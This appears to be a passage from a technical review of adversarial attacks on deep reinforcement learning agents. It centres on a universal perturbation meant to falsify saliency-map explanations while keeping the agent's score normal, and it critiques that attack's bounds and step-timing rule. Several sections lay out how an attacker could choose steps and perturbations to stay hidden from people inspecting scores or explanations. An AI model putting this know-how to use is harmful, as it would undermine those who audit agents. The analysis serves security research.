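Researchers should then test the same perturbation over whole episodes, so that the return and the joint success rate describe one attack. They would also need to report how much each result varies across episodes and separately trained agents, compare the attack with one applied at a random 10% of steps, and repeat the test for each training method and kind of saliency map. Huai and colleagues describe four saliency methods but tested the universal attack only on the Jacobian map, so the two methods that hide or blur parts of the frame remain untested against it.

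Finally, the researchers would have to show that the map is informative without an attack. Saulières describes two suitable tests in a survey of explainable reinforcement learning. The first, a sanity check, randomizes the network's layers one after another and draws a new map each time. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network has learned. The second, the insertion metric, starts from a heavily disturbed frame and restores the correct pixels, beginning with the most salient. If the agent's evaluation of its chosen action recovers quickly, the pixels marked as salient matter to that evaluation.

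The insertion metric could also expose a misleading map. Suppose a patch makes the agent wrongly move up, but the map gives the patch its lowest scores. If the attacked frame were restored in the map's order, the patch would return last, and the agent would tend to prefer the wrong action only near the end. With a faithful map, the patch would return early, and the agent would prefer the wrong action from then on. Such tests were not yet established when the Pong experiment appeared in 2020. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, published the following year, describes itself as the first computational evaluation of how faithful different saliency maps are to deep reinforcement learning agents.

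### Later work, 2021 to 2026

No replication or extension of the universal attack on explanations seems to have appeared between 2021 and October 2026. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers and credited Huai and colleagues with the first attack on explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents, "with currently no consecutive directly related work." They mention the poisoning attack from that paper but not the universal one. All the attacks on explanations in their main table target models for images, tables or text, and they discuss reinforcement learning only as a direction for future research.

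More recent surveys show little sign of change. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed attacks published from 2021 to 2025 and sorted them by whether the attacker perturbs the state, the action, the reward or the model. They list explainability among the needs for future research. The attacks surveyed by Cheng and colleagues exploit explanations but do not try to falsify them.

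*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) introduces two universal attacks on agents' actions that are fast enough to use during play. On some tasks, including Pong, they completely destroyed the agents' performance. Even agents trained with a leading robustness method became less effective once the perturbation budget reached 0.05, less than half the 0.12 in the Pong illustration. These results strengthen the case that a universal perturbation can control what an Atari agent does. But the attacks aim to do as much damage as possible rather than keep the return normal, and the study measures lost performance, not changes in saliency maps.

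*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also limits the damage an attack does, but its purpose is to train agents that withstand attacks rather than to deceive an inspector. It uses learned Q-values to choose how strong an attack should be, whereas Huai and colleagues use them to choose when to attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, combine a universal perturbation with feature attributions to attack a network intrusion detector trained by reinforcement learning. They use the attributions to make the attack stronger and do not try to mislead anyone who reads them.

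The lack of follow-up may be partly because no public code for the universal attack has turned up. The public code for the 2020 paper, in Renqin Cai's repository *MPDRLI*, implements the poisoning attack instead. Anyone repeating the Pong experiment would have to write the universal attack from scratch and decide whether $\delta$ replaces the pixels or is added to them.

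## How much reward the attack costs the agent

Most attacks on reinforcement learning agents aim to lower the return. Huai and colleagues try to avoid lowering it, because a falling return can reveal the attack, a weakness they criticise in earlier attacks on agents.

Even a small loss of reward can be detected over enough episodes. Suppose an agent's score varies between episodes with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attack lowers the average by half of $\sigma$. After 16 episodes, the average will typically be two standard errors below normal. For a loss of a tenth of $\sigma$, this takes about 400 episodes. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a more sensitive test that accounts for dependence between rewards within an episode. It needs no model of the environment and no access to the agent's internals, and it was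 often more powerful than standard tests by orders of magnitude. However, the experiments used modified environments, not adversarial attacks.

The attacker would like to know beforehand how much an attack can reduce the agent's return. Huai and colleagues give two theorems that bound this loss and a lemma about which steps to attack.

### The first bound exceeds any possible loss

Let $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the perturbed version of $s$. Huai and colleagues model the attack as a new environment in which the next state follows $P(\cdot \mid \tilde{s},a)$. They assume that no single reward is larger than $R$ in size, and that a perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$ changes the next-state probabilities by at most $L\varepsilon$ in total. If $V^*$ and $V_1^*$ are the best achievable values in the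 original and attacked environments, Theorem 1 gives

$$\max_s |V^*(s) - V_1^*(s)| \leq \frac{\gamma R L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.12$. With $R = 1$ and $L = 1$, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.12 / 0.0001 = 1{,}188$. But if every reward lies between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so two values cannot differ by more than 200. The theorem improves on this limit only if $L\varepsilon$ is below about 0.02. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be less than about a sixth of the budget used in the experiments.

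Setting $L$ to 1 is generous. In a deterministic game, each state and action lead to exactly one next state. Any perturbation that changes this next state, however small, moves all the probability from one state to another, a total change of 2. At $\varepsilon = 0.12$, $L$ would then have to be at least 17, and the bound would rise to 19,800.

The bound is so loose because it includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here, twice. The first arises because roughly 100 future steps count substantially toward the return, and the second because the proof allows for a disturbance at any of those steps to eliminate all the reward that follows. Huai and colleagues also consider a version in which the reward depends on the perturbed state. If the corresponding constant for the rewards is 1, the bound rises only from 1,188 to 1,200.

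Comparing $V^*$ and $V_1^*$ is also a problem because $V_1^*$ belongs to an agent that has adapted to the attack, while the attacker needs to know how the original agent performs under it. Suppose an agent earns a point for pressing left in state A and for pressing right in state B, and the attack makes each state look like the other. An agent retrained under this attack would swap the buttons and lose nothing, so the two best values are equal. The original agent would press the wrong button every time and earn no points.

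### The second bound covers only minute perturbations

Theorem 2 keeps the original policy and counts the reward from $T$ attacked steps. Let $|S|$ be the number of states, $G_T$ the largest possible return over $T$ steps, and $\omega$ the change in return that the attacker will tolerate. The constant $l$ does for rewards what $L$ does for transitions. The theorem guarantees that the return over those steps changes by at most $\omega$ if

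$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{1}{\max(L,l)}\left(\frac{\omega}{12\,|S|\,T\,G_T}\right)^2$$

For a small environment with 1,000 states, 10 steps, a maximum return of 10, a tolerance of 1 and both constants set to 1, the denominator is 1.2 million, so $\varepsilon$ must be below about $7 \times 10^{-13}$. An ordinary digital image could not store a change that small, because each of its 255 brightness steps is about 0.004. The budget of 0.12 is about 170 billion times larger than this limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.12$, the theorem guarantees only that a return of at most 10 will change by no more than about 416,000.

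This is worse in Atari games, because the permitted perturbation shrinks with the square of the number of states. The ball alone can be in 6,400 places on an 80 × 80 frame, and with 6,400 states the permitted perturbation is 41 times smaller than with 1,000.

Huai and colleagues present the theorem as support for the attack's stealthiness when the perturbation is small, but every perturbation they report using is too large to count as small in this sense. The theorem also covers only $T$ steps, so it leaves out delayed losses. In Pong, a wrong move loses a point only when the ball passes the paddle, which may happen after step $T$.

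### The theorems disturb the environment and leave the agent alone

In the threat model, the attacker changes what the agent sees but not the state of the game. The agent picks a wrong action $\tilde{a}$, and the next state follows $P(\cdot \mid s,\tilde{a})$. In the theorems, the next state instead follows $P(\cdot \mid \tilde{s},a)$, as if the perturbed frame were real. Theorem 2 also has the agent take the action it would choose on the clean frame, so the perturbation changes the game's state but not the agent's action, which is the reverse of the actual attack.

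A patch in an empty corner of a Pong frame may make the agent move its paddle up when it should go down, and miss the ball. In the theorems' model, the paddle still goes down, and the game then continues as it would from the patched frame. Pong has no rule for a patched frame, because it calculates the next frame from its own memory and not from the pixels. But if the patch leaves the ball and paddles where they are, the natural reading is that it doesn't change the next state. $L$ and $l$ could then be zero, and both theorems would put the loss at zero. Yet Korkmaz made a Pong agent play as badly as possible by perturbing only its observations. So the theorems do not limit the loss from this attack, even when the bounds they give are small.

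A model that fits the threat was available by then. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built ADV².) An adversary $\nu$ replaces the state $s$ with $\nu(s)$, chosen from a permitted set, and the agent acts on $\nu(s)$ while the environment continues from $s$. The value of a state under attack satisfies

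$$\tilde{V}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

The perturbation appears only inside the policy $\pi$. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the attacked agent is equivalent to one that sees the true state but follows a different policy. This is still the standard setup, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same rule for the next state.

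Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the best policy collects no reward at all under attack, while an agent that acts at random loses nothing. They also prove a bound. The largest loss in any state is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max|R| \; \times \; D$$

where $D$ is the greatest shift in action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the number in front of $D$ is 19,802. The bound drops below 200 only when $D$ is below about 0.01. If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, any attack that changes the action moves all of the probability, and $D$ is 1. This bound describes the right situation, then, but it gives the attacker no more practical guidance than Theorem 1. Zhang and colleagues wanted it for another purpose, to justify a method of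 robust training.

### What a fitting bound would need

All these bounds assume the worst case at every step. This attacker acts on a minority of steps and tries to pick harmless ones, so a useful bound has to depend on which steps it picks and how much reward a wrong action loses at them.

A standard result called the performance difference lemma does this. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to analyse a much more destructive attack. Applied to an agent that always takes its highest-rated action and has no memory, it gives

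$$V^\pi(s_0) - V^{\text{attacked}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t k_t \Big(Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_t,\tilde{a}_t)\Big)\right]$$

Here $k_t$ is 1 at attacked steps and 0 elsewhere, so steps without an attack add nothing. $a_t$ is the action the agent would have taken on the clean frame, and $\tilde{a}_t$ is the one it takes on the perturbed frame. The average is over the states the agent visits while under attack.

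Suppose the attacker perturbs every tenth step and each wrong action loses the agent at most 0.02. The total loss is then at most $0.02/(1 - 0.99^{10})$, or about 0.21. This bound is small enough to be useful, and it doesn't depend on $L$ or the number of states.

The formula holds only under strict conditions, however. The limit of 0.02 must hold in the states the agent reaches under attack, not only in normal play. The formula also requires the policy's true Q-values, which a network only estimates. With the recurrent A3C agents, the patch can also change actions at later steps, when the attacker does nothing.

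Discounting can also hide a loss that a person watching the score would notice, even when the bound on the discounted return is small. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point lost at step 500 lowers the return from the start of the episode by less than 0.007, but it lowers the score by a full point. The attacker could repeat the calculation without discounting. If each of 100 attacked steps in a 1,000-step episode lowered the final score by at most 0.02 points, the total loss would be at most 2 points. An attacker with a copy of the agent and the game could instead measure the average score over a few hundred attacked episodes.

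### Low variance does not always mean low cost

Huai and colleagues use Lemma 3 to justify attacking the steps with the lowest Q-value variance. It states that, of two observations, attacking the one with the higher variance leaves the agent with an equal or lower expected return. Their appendix proves the two theorems but not this lemma, which is false in general.

The table gives three sets of Q-values for an agent that has three actions and would normally take the first. The last three columns show how much return the agent loses if the attack makes it take the best alternative, a random alternative or the worst one.

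| Q-values | Variance | Best alternative | Random alternative | Worst alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 0) | 33.3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (5, 1, 1) | 5.3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An attacker who followed the variance rule would avoid the first state and attack the third. But the agent loses no reward if it switches to the other good action in the first state, while any change of action in the third loses it 4. The rule also fails when the attack doesn't happen to pick another good action. The second state has much lower variance than the first, yet a random wrong action there loses more reward.

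The variance measures how spread out all the Q-values are, but the attacker's loss depends only on the Q-values of the action the agent would have taken and the action it takes instead.

With two actions whose Q-values differ by $d$, the variance is $d^2/2$, so a lower variance always means a smaller loss from choosing the wrong action. But the lemma compares returns from the start of the episode, so timing also matters. A mistake with a gap of 4 at the first step lowers the discounted return by 4, while one with a gap of 10 at step 100 lowers it by only about 3.7. The variances are 8 and 50, so the rule again favours the mistake that lowers the return more.

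The rule is much safer when the variance is very low in absolute terms. For any number of actions $|A|$,

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a) \leq \sqrt{2\,(|A|-1)\,\text{Var}(Q(s))}$$

With six actions and a variance of 0.0001, no wrong action can lose the agent more than about 0.03 in reward. A fixed cutoff at that variance would prevent the attack from causing larger losses. Huai and colleagues instead attacked the lowest-ranked 10% of steps, whatever their variance. That may work well in Pong, where the ball is often far from the agent's paddle. In a game with few idle moments, the lowest 10% could include steps where a wrong action loses a lot of reward.

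A better rule would use the difference between the Q-value of the original action and that of the action the agent picks on the perturbed frame. Either rule requires extra work for an A3C agent, since A3C does not learn Q-values. Huai and colleagues do not explain how they would obtain them.

Another approach is to learn from experience where the agent's decisions don't matter. StateMask, a method that *RICE* (2024) uses to improve training, trains a second network to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one, with the aim of leaving the final reward unchanged. Never replacing an action would achieve this, so the training also has to encourage replacements, much as the attack's objective rewards attacked steps. Unlike the variance rule, StateMask accounts for the combined effect of many wrong actions in the same episode. It was designed to explain agents,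 but an attacker could use the steps where it replaces actions as a schedule for when to attack.

### The attack stays hidden where decisions matter least

In a game of Pong described by Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, perturbing the frame at step 25, when the ball is far from the agent's paddle, has no effect on the reward. At step 84, when the ball is about to reach the paddle, the same kind of perturbation changes the agent's action from up to down, and the agent misses the ball. An attacker who wants the agent's score to stay normal has to prefer moments like step 25.

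This limits what the attack can do. If the attacker is willing to make the agent lose one point, it can cause fifty wrong actions that lose 0.02 points each, or a single wrong action that loses the whole point. An attack that runs continually must therefore stick to decisions that hardly matter, and the misleading saliency maps will be for those decisions. Someone who wants to know why the agent lost a point would look at the frames just before the miss, which this attacker would usually have left alone.

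A rare attack on an important decision is still possible. One extra missed ball would not stand out in a long game, and one wrong treatment would barely change the average outcome over thousands of patients. In the sepsis example of Huai and colleagues, the attacker might care only about that one treatment. But the low-variance rule would not select that step, because Q-values should be widely spread when the choice of treatment matters.

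### How few steps can ruin an agent

Research on when to attack has mostly pursued the opposite aim, to do as much damage as possible in as few steps as possible. Lin and colleagues measure how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a)$$

For a DQN, the attack first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. Whenever $c(s)$ reaches a threshold, it applies a new perturbation that pushes the agent towards its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage, on average, as attacking all of them.

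The Critical Point Attack of Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020, *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*) needed far fewer steps because it estimates the consequences of an attack before making it. It uses a model of the environment to predict what will happen after each possible sequence of wrong actions, then compares the predicted state with the one the agent would otherwise have reached. In the driving simulator TORCS, for example, the attacker tries 200 steering angles, predicts the car's distance from the centre of the road three steps later, and attacks if any of those angles would take the car far enough off course. These predictions identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

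The Critical Point Attack requires someone to define what counts as danger in each environment. The Antagonist Attack avoids this by training a second agent to decide when to attack and which wrong action to cause. The second agent's reward is the negative of the victim's. The table gives the number of attacked steps each method needed.

| Environment | Lin and colleagues' timing rule | Critical Point Attack | Antagonist Attack |
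|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not reported |

On four simulated robots, the Antagonist Attack needed one to five steps. The Atari figure of two steps is only the minimum for making the paddle miss the ball once, so losing a full game of Pong, which runs to 21 points, would take about 42. Sun and colleagues write that the earlier method has to attack 25% of all steps, but in their own tests it matched their results by attacking 9% in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout.

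They observed that in TORCS, the timing rule of Lin and colleagues often selected straight stretches of road, where the agent strongly preferred one action although a mistake would not have caused a crash. The dangerous moments came near corners. A strong preference is therefore an unreliable sign that a decision matters. This evidence applies only partly to the variance rule, because Lin and colleagues' rule used the policy's probabilities, whereas accurate Q-values would reflect the later consequences of a mistake. But an attacker who has to estimate Q-values could make similar errors.

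He and colleagues perturbed every observation rather than only selected ones. Their attack uses a transformer, a network designed for sequences, to generate each perturbation based on the preceding ones and on estimates of which perturbations most reduce the agent's long-term reward. In Breakout, a DQN agent scored 355.83 on average without an attack. With full access to the agent, their attack reduced this by 98%, to 6.56, and another recent attack that learns from the agent's rewards reduced it to 6.42. A simple gradient attack reduced it to 34.30. The timing rule of Lin and colleagues, which attacks only at selected moments, reduced it by 84%, to 57.68. He and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the difficulty of locating critical states. They also report that their perturbations are hard for detectors of adversarial images to catch, but anyone monitoring the score would quickly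 notice a 98% drop.

Methods for choosing which steps to attack increasingly account for effects beyond the immediate action. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack that steers the agent towards states where it is especially vulnerable, to reduce its return as much as possible within a fixed perturbation budget. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack on teams of agents. The attack uses a planner to look 20 steps ahead and favours starting where it would cause the largest total fall in Q-value over several steps.

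An attacker who wants to stay hidden could reverse this criterion and perturb the steps where the predicted fall is smallest. This would address the main weakness of the variance rule, because it estimates the harm from the attack itself. But the predictions would have to be accurate. An attacker who perturbs 10% of a 1,000-step episode must choose 100 steps, and the Pong results of Sun and colleagues suggest that two bad choices in a row can be enough to lose a point.

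## What the attacker must know, compute and change

An attack may reduce the agent's reward. It also requires changing pixels, computing time, knowledge of the agent and control over the channel that carries its observations. The table compares these requirements for a universal attack and for one that computes a new perturbation for every input. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports the computing times, measured on agents playing Pong.

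| Cost and unit | New perturbation for each input | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel (share of the brightness range) | 0.01 | 0.01 across the frame, or 0.12 in the corner patch of Huai and colleagues |
| Area changed (share of the frame) | up to 100% | up to 100%, or 6% to 25% for the corner patch |
| Computation before the episode (seconds) | 0 | 5 to 138 |
| Computation during the episode (milliseconds per perturbation) | 1.3 to 2.1 | 0.027 |
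| Access to the model before the episode | none | parameters |
| Access to the model during the episode | parameters | none to apply it, but Q-values at every step to time it as Huai and colleagues do |
| Frames the attacker must be able to alter | new frames and those in the agent's memory | new frames |

A universal attack does most of its computation before the episode starts and needs less control over the agent's input, but it still requires the agent's parameters.

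A small patch can change a frame more than a perturbation that covers the whole frame. If every pixel in an 84 × 84 frame changes by the full 0.01, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.84. A patch that changes each pixel by 0.12 has a length of 2.4 if it is 20 × 20 and 4.8 if it is 40 × 40. These lengths assume that the attacker adds the patch to the frame instead of replacing the pixels.

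### Attacking Atari agents in real time

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* tests attacks on agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway trained with DQN, A2C (a close relative of A3C) and PPO (proximal policy optimization, which limits how much the policy changes in each update). The attacks target only the agents' actions, so the results don't show whether an attack this fast could also mislead someone who inspects a saliency map.

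The attacker copies the agent's network and records one episode of normal play. For two of the attacks, the attacker then keeps only the recorded states that satisfy

$$\text{Var}_a\left[\text{softmax}\,Q(s,a)\right] \geq \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the average of this variance over the episode. These are the states in which the agent most clearly prefers some actions to others. Huai and colleagues attack at the opposite end of the scale.

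UAP-S, the first attack, applies the image-by-image method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to the selected states, changing the agent's action instead of an image's label. It stops when the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the states or after a maximum number of passes. Each state consists of four frames, and UAP-S computes a separate pattern for each frame.

UAP-O uses the same pattern in all four frames. The attack finds this pattern by averaging the steps that UAP-S would take. If the best changes to one pixel were +0.004, +0.002, 0 and −0.002 in the four frames, UAP-O would add 0.001 in each.

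The third attack, OSFW(U), takes a single step based on the first $k$ recorded states, without selecting the important ones:

$$r = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\nabla_{s_i}\left[-\log Q(s_i,\hat{a}_i)\right]\right)$$

Here $\hat{a}_i$ is the action the agent chose in state $s_i$. The attack changes each pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$, in the direction that lowers the chosen action's score on average. It extends OSFW, an earlier attack that computes a new perturbation at the start of every episode.

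The table gives the results for DQN agents with a budget of 0.01. The times are for Pong, and the scores are averages over ten episodes. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a similar single step but computes a new one for every state.

| Attack | Preparation (seconds) | Time during play (milliseconds) | Pong score | Freeway score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM | 0 | 1.3 per state | −21.0 | 0.0 |
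| OSFW | 0 | 5,300 | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| UAP-S | 36.4 | 0.027 | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138.3 | 0.027 | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 | 0.027 | −21.0 | 0.5 |

A Pong score of −21 is the worst possible. The budget of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image, and random noise within the same limit had no significant effect. UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every Atari experiment once the budget reached 0.004, about one brightness level. At 0.01, every attack destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway.

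The games run at 60 frames per second, so a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. After the DQN agent processes its input and acts, 16.3 milliseconds remain for the attacker. OSFW takes far longer than this, so the attacker would have to pause the game to use it. But FGSM takes only about a twelfth of the available time, so an attacker who only wants to change the agent's actions doesn't need the speed of a universal perturbation.

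Speed matters more if the attacker also wants to control the saliency map. ADV², the joint attack on image classifiers, could take 400 gradient steps to reach the wrong class before it began to adjust the map. At 1.3 milliseconds per step, that would take 520 milliseconds, during which about 31 new frames would arrive. This estimate is rough because it combines the step count of one attack with the step time of another. The steps that adjust the map would be slower, since they need second derivatives. A universal joint attack would do this work in advance and then add the result to each frame in a few hundredths of a millisecond.

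### Writing to frames the agent has already stored

The study gives a better reason to prefer universal perturbations to FGSM. The attacker can compute a universal perturbation before the first frame arrives and add it to each frame on the way in. FGSM needs all the frames the agent will act on, so if the agent acts on four at a time, three are already in its memory when the perturbation is ready. The attacker would have to alter the memory to change them. But an attacker who could do that could replace the frames with anything and would hardly need an adversarial perturbation, so the researchers assume that the attacker can read the memory but not alter it.

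UAP-S also requires the attacker to know whether a frame will be first, second, third or fourth in its group, because it uses a different pattern for each position. In the setup the researchers describe, the agent builds each state from a new group of four frames, so the attacker can cycle through the patterns. Many Atari agents instead keep a sliding window, in which each new frame pushes out the oldest. A frame then moves from fourth place to third, second and first, and no single pattern suits all four positions. UAP-O would still work because it uses the same pattern for all four positions.

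A sliding window also creates a problem for attacks that perturb only selected steps, such as Huai and colleagues'. A patch added to one frame would remain in the agent's input for the next three decisions. In an episode of 1,000 decisions, an attacker who altered 100 well-separated frames would affect up to 400 decisions, including some with high Q-value variance that the attacker meant to avoid. To keep the attack to 100 decisions, the attacker would need write access to the memory to clean the stored frames afterwards. Huai and colleagues' formula does not account for this carryover, because it changes the whole state at an attacked step and leaves the next one clean.

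### Controlling a robot through its sensors

The real-time attacks are harder to apply when an action is a list of numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints, because the network then has no Q-value for each possible action. For Walker2d and Humanoid, two robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the researchers instead looked for a universal perturbation that lowered the critic's estimate of the state's value $V(s)$.

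These attacks also reduced the return, and adding the perturbation took less than 0.03 milliseconds. But the attacks needed a budget of about 0.2 to fool the agents effectively. The robots' inputs are sensor readings, so this budget is not directly comparable with a change in pixel brightness. The researchers explain that lowering the critic's estimate need not make the agent choose a worse action, because the policy might output the same forces even when that estimate is wrongly low. They suggest attacking the policy itself in future work.

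### Choosing when to attack requires the Q-values

Adding Huai and colleagues' perturbation to a frame requires no information about the agent, but choosing when to add it requires the Q-values, which depend on the current state. Their claim that an attacker can apply the perturbation "without accessing the target victim DRL model at test time" is therefore true only of adding it.

With a DQN agent, the attacker can get around this by running a copy of the network on the same frames, without contacting the victim. In the Pong timings, the DQN agent took roughly 0.4 milliseconds to process a state and act. Running the copy would therefore take more than ten times as long as adding the perturbation, but only a small part of the time between frames. The attacker still has to read every frame, including the 90% left unchanged.

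A copy of an A3C agent is not enough for the attacker, because the agent's network does not output Q-values. The network that Huai and colleagues describe has one output for each action and one more, presumably for the value of the state. The action probabilities can't replace the Q-values, because they do not show how much reward depends on the choice. An agent that picks "up" with probability 0.9 and "down" with probability 0.1 might lose 0.01 points or 5 points by choosing "down".

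One way to obtain the missing Q-values is to try each action in a simulator and use the critic to evaluate the state that follows:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

In Pong, this means simulating six actions at every step in a second copy of the game that starts from the same state. If the agent has a recurrent layer, the attacker must also reproduce its memory by running a copy of the agent on every frame the agent has received since the episode began, including the perturbed ones.

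The same difficulty arises in the real-time attacks on A2C and PPO agents. The paper says the attacker can obtain Q-values by calculating the critic's value for each action. But a critic that receives only the state gives the same value for every action, so taken literally, this method would make the variance zero in every state.

Another option is to train a separate Q-network on records of the agent's play. This takes more preparation, and errors in the network's estimates could lead the attacker to perturb important steps. In a simple game, the attacker could do without Q-values. In Pong, two consecutive frames show whether the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle, and the attacker could attack only then. Writing such a rule requires understanding the game, and it would be much harder to write one for the sepsis treatment in Huai and colleagues' example.

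### Attacking one agent with a perturbation made for another

An attacker without the victim's parameters could fit a perturbation to a different agent and hope that it also works on the victim. Korkmaz found that one attack did great damage even across games and training methods, while another often did no more damage than random noise. The evidence from agents trained for the same game is also mixed.

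In *FLARE*, Tekgul and Asokan (2023) looked for universal perturbations that do *not* transfer, to help owners recognise stolen agents. A perturbation can serve as a fingerprint if it makes an agent and its copies commit the same mistakes but affects independently trained agents differently.

To make a fingerprint, the owner searches for a perturbation that changes the original agent's actions while having as little effect as possible on several independently trained agents. To test a suspected copy, a verifier adds the perturbation to the suspected copy's observations for 40 steps, starting at a random point in the game. The verifier also gives these frames to the original agent and counts how often the two agents choose the same action. If they agree at least half the time, the test counts as a vote for "stolen". The final decision is the majority vote of up to ten fingerprints.

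Tekgul and Asokan tested agents for Pong and MsPacman, with a budget of 0.05. Unmodified copies agreed with the original almost every time, while independent agents agreed less than half the time on average. In another test, they removed the part of the search that protects independent agents, so this unrestricted perturbation could transfer to them. The table shows the rate of agreement in each case. The modified copies had been trained for another 200 episodes, and their figures are for the original fingerprints. "Closest agent" means an independently trained agent that behaved similarly to the one the unrestricted perturbation was made for.

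| Game and training method | Modified copy | Closest agent, unrestricted perturbation | Other independent agents, unrestricted perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Pong, PPO | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| MsPacman, A2C | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| MsPacman, DQN | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| MsPacman, PPO | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The two lowest figures for modified copies come from agents that the extra training had badly damaged. Their performance losses were 0.87 and 0.51, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the worst possible play). In Pong, where the copies still played perfectly, the fingerprints survived well. An attacker with a slightly outdated copy of an agent may therefore still be able to attack the current version.

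The unrestricted perturbations rarely produced the same actions in independent agents, except among PPO agents in Pong. With budgets of 0.1 or more, agreement among the other PPO agents in MsPacman also rose to between 0.50 and 0.80.

However, low agreement does not prove that an attack has failed. If a perturbation makes one agent move up and another stay still when both should move down, it has fooled both, but their agreement is zero. Agreement can also be high when the attack has no effect, if the two agents would have chosen the same action anyway. Huai and colleagues' attacker needs only to cause some wrong action, so the most relevant figure would be how often the perturbation changes each independent agent's action, which the agreement rates do not measure.

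The size of a perturbation also seems to affect how well it survives changes to the agent. Tekgul and Asokan compared their fingerprints, which use the full budget, with perturbations from the UAP method, which stops soon after crossing a decision boundary. They tested both on copies with 200 episodes of extra training, in states where the copy and the original would normally choose the same action. In Pong, agreement was 0.94 for the fingerprints and 0.78 for the UAP perturbations with A2C agents, 0.92 and 0.12 with DQN, and 0.98 and 0.40 with PPO. A small shift in the boundary can be enough to undo a perturbation that barely crossed it. The attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because UAP-S and UAP-O tend to produce smaller, less visible perturbations than FGSM for the same budget.

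An attacker could also try to build a copy of the agent from its observed behaviour. Tekgul and Asokan tried an existing method for this but could not get good copies, possibly because its inventors had tested it on simpler tasks. For an attack on explanations, the copy would have to match more than the victim's actions. Two agents can choose the same actions and still have different gradients, so a perturbation hidden on the copy's saliency map may be visible on the victim's. None of the studies of transfer between agents tested this.

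### Using explanations to allocate the budget

An attacker who can change only a few features can use an explanation of the model to choose which ones. PX-UAP, an attack on network intrusion detectors by Zhang and colleagues (not the group that created ADV²), applies this idea to a universal perturbation. The detector receives 76 numbers describing a network connection, or flow, and labels it as benign or malicious. The attacker wants it to label malicious flows as benign. The detector is a DQN with two outputs, but it effectively works as a classifier because it labels each flow separately.

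The attack does not use an explanation at the start. It takes a small sample of flows and, for each one still classified correctly under the current perturbation, generates ten adversarial versions and measures how far each lies beyond the decision boundary. It then selects the farthest version and updates the universal perturbation in the direction that would increase this distance. The reasoning is that a perturbation that moves one flow far across the boundary will probably move similar flows across it too.

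The attack then uses integrated gradients to score how much each feature contributes to the "benign" output, averages the scores over 10,000 flows and scales them to lie between −1 and 1. If $v$ is the universal perturbation and $m$ contains the scores, the new perturbation is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{v \odot \text{softmax}(m)}{\|v \odot \text{softmax}(m)\|_2}$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights, and the division restores the permitted Euclidean length. Suppose three features have scores of 1, 0 and −1, and the original perturbation changes each by 0.058, which gives it a length of 0.1. The weights are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new perturbation changes the features by 0.093, 0.034 and 0.013. Its length is still 0.1, but most of the change is now in the feature that contributes most to a "benign" label.

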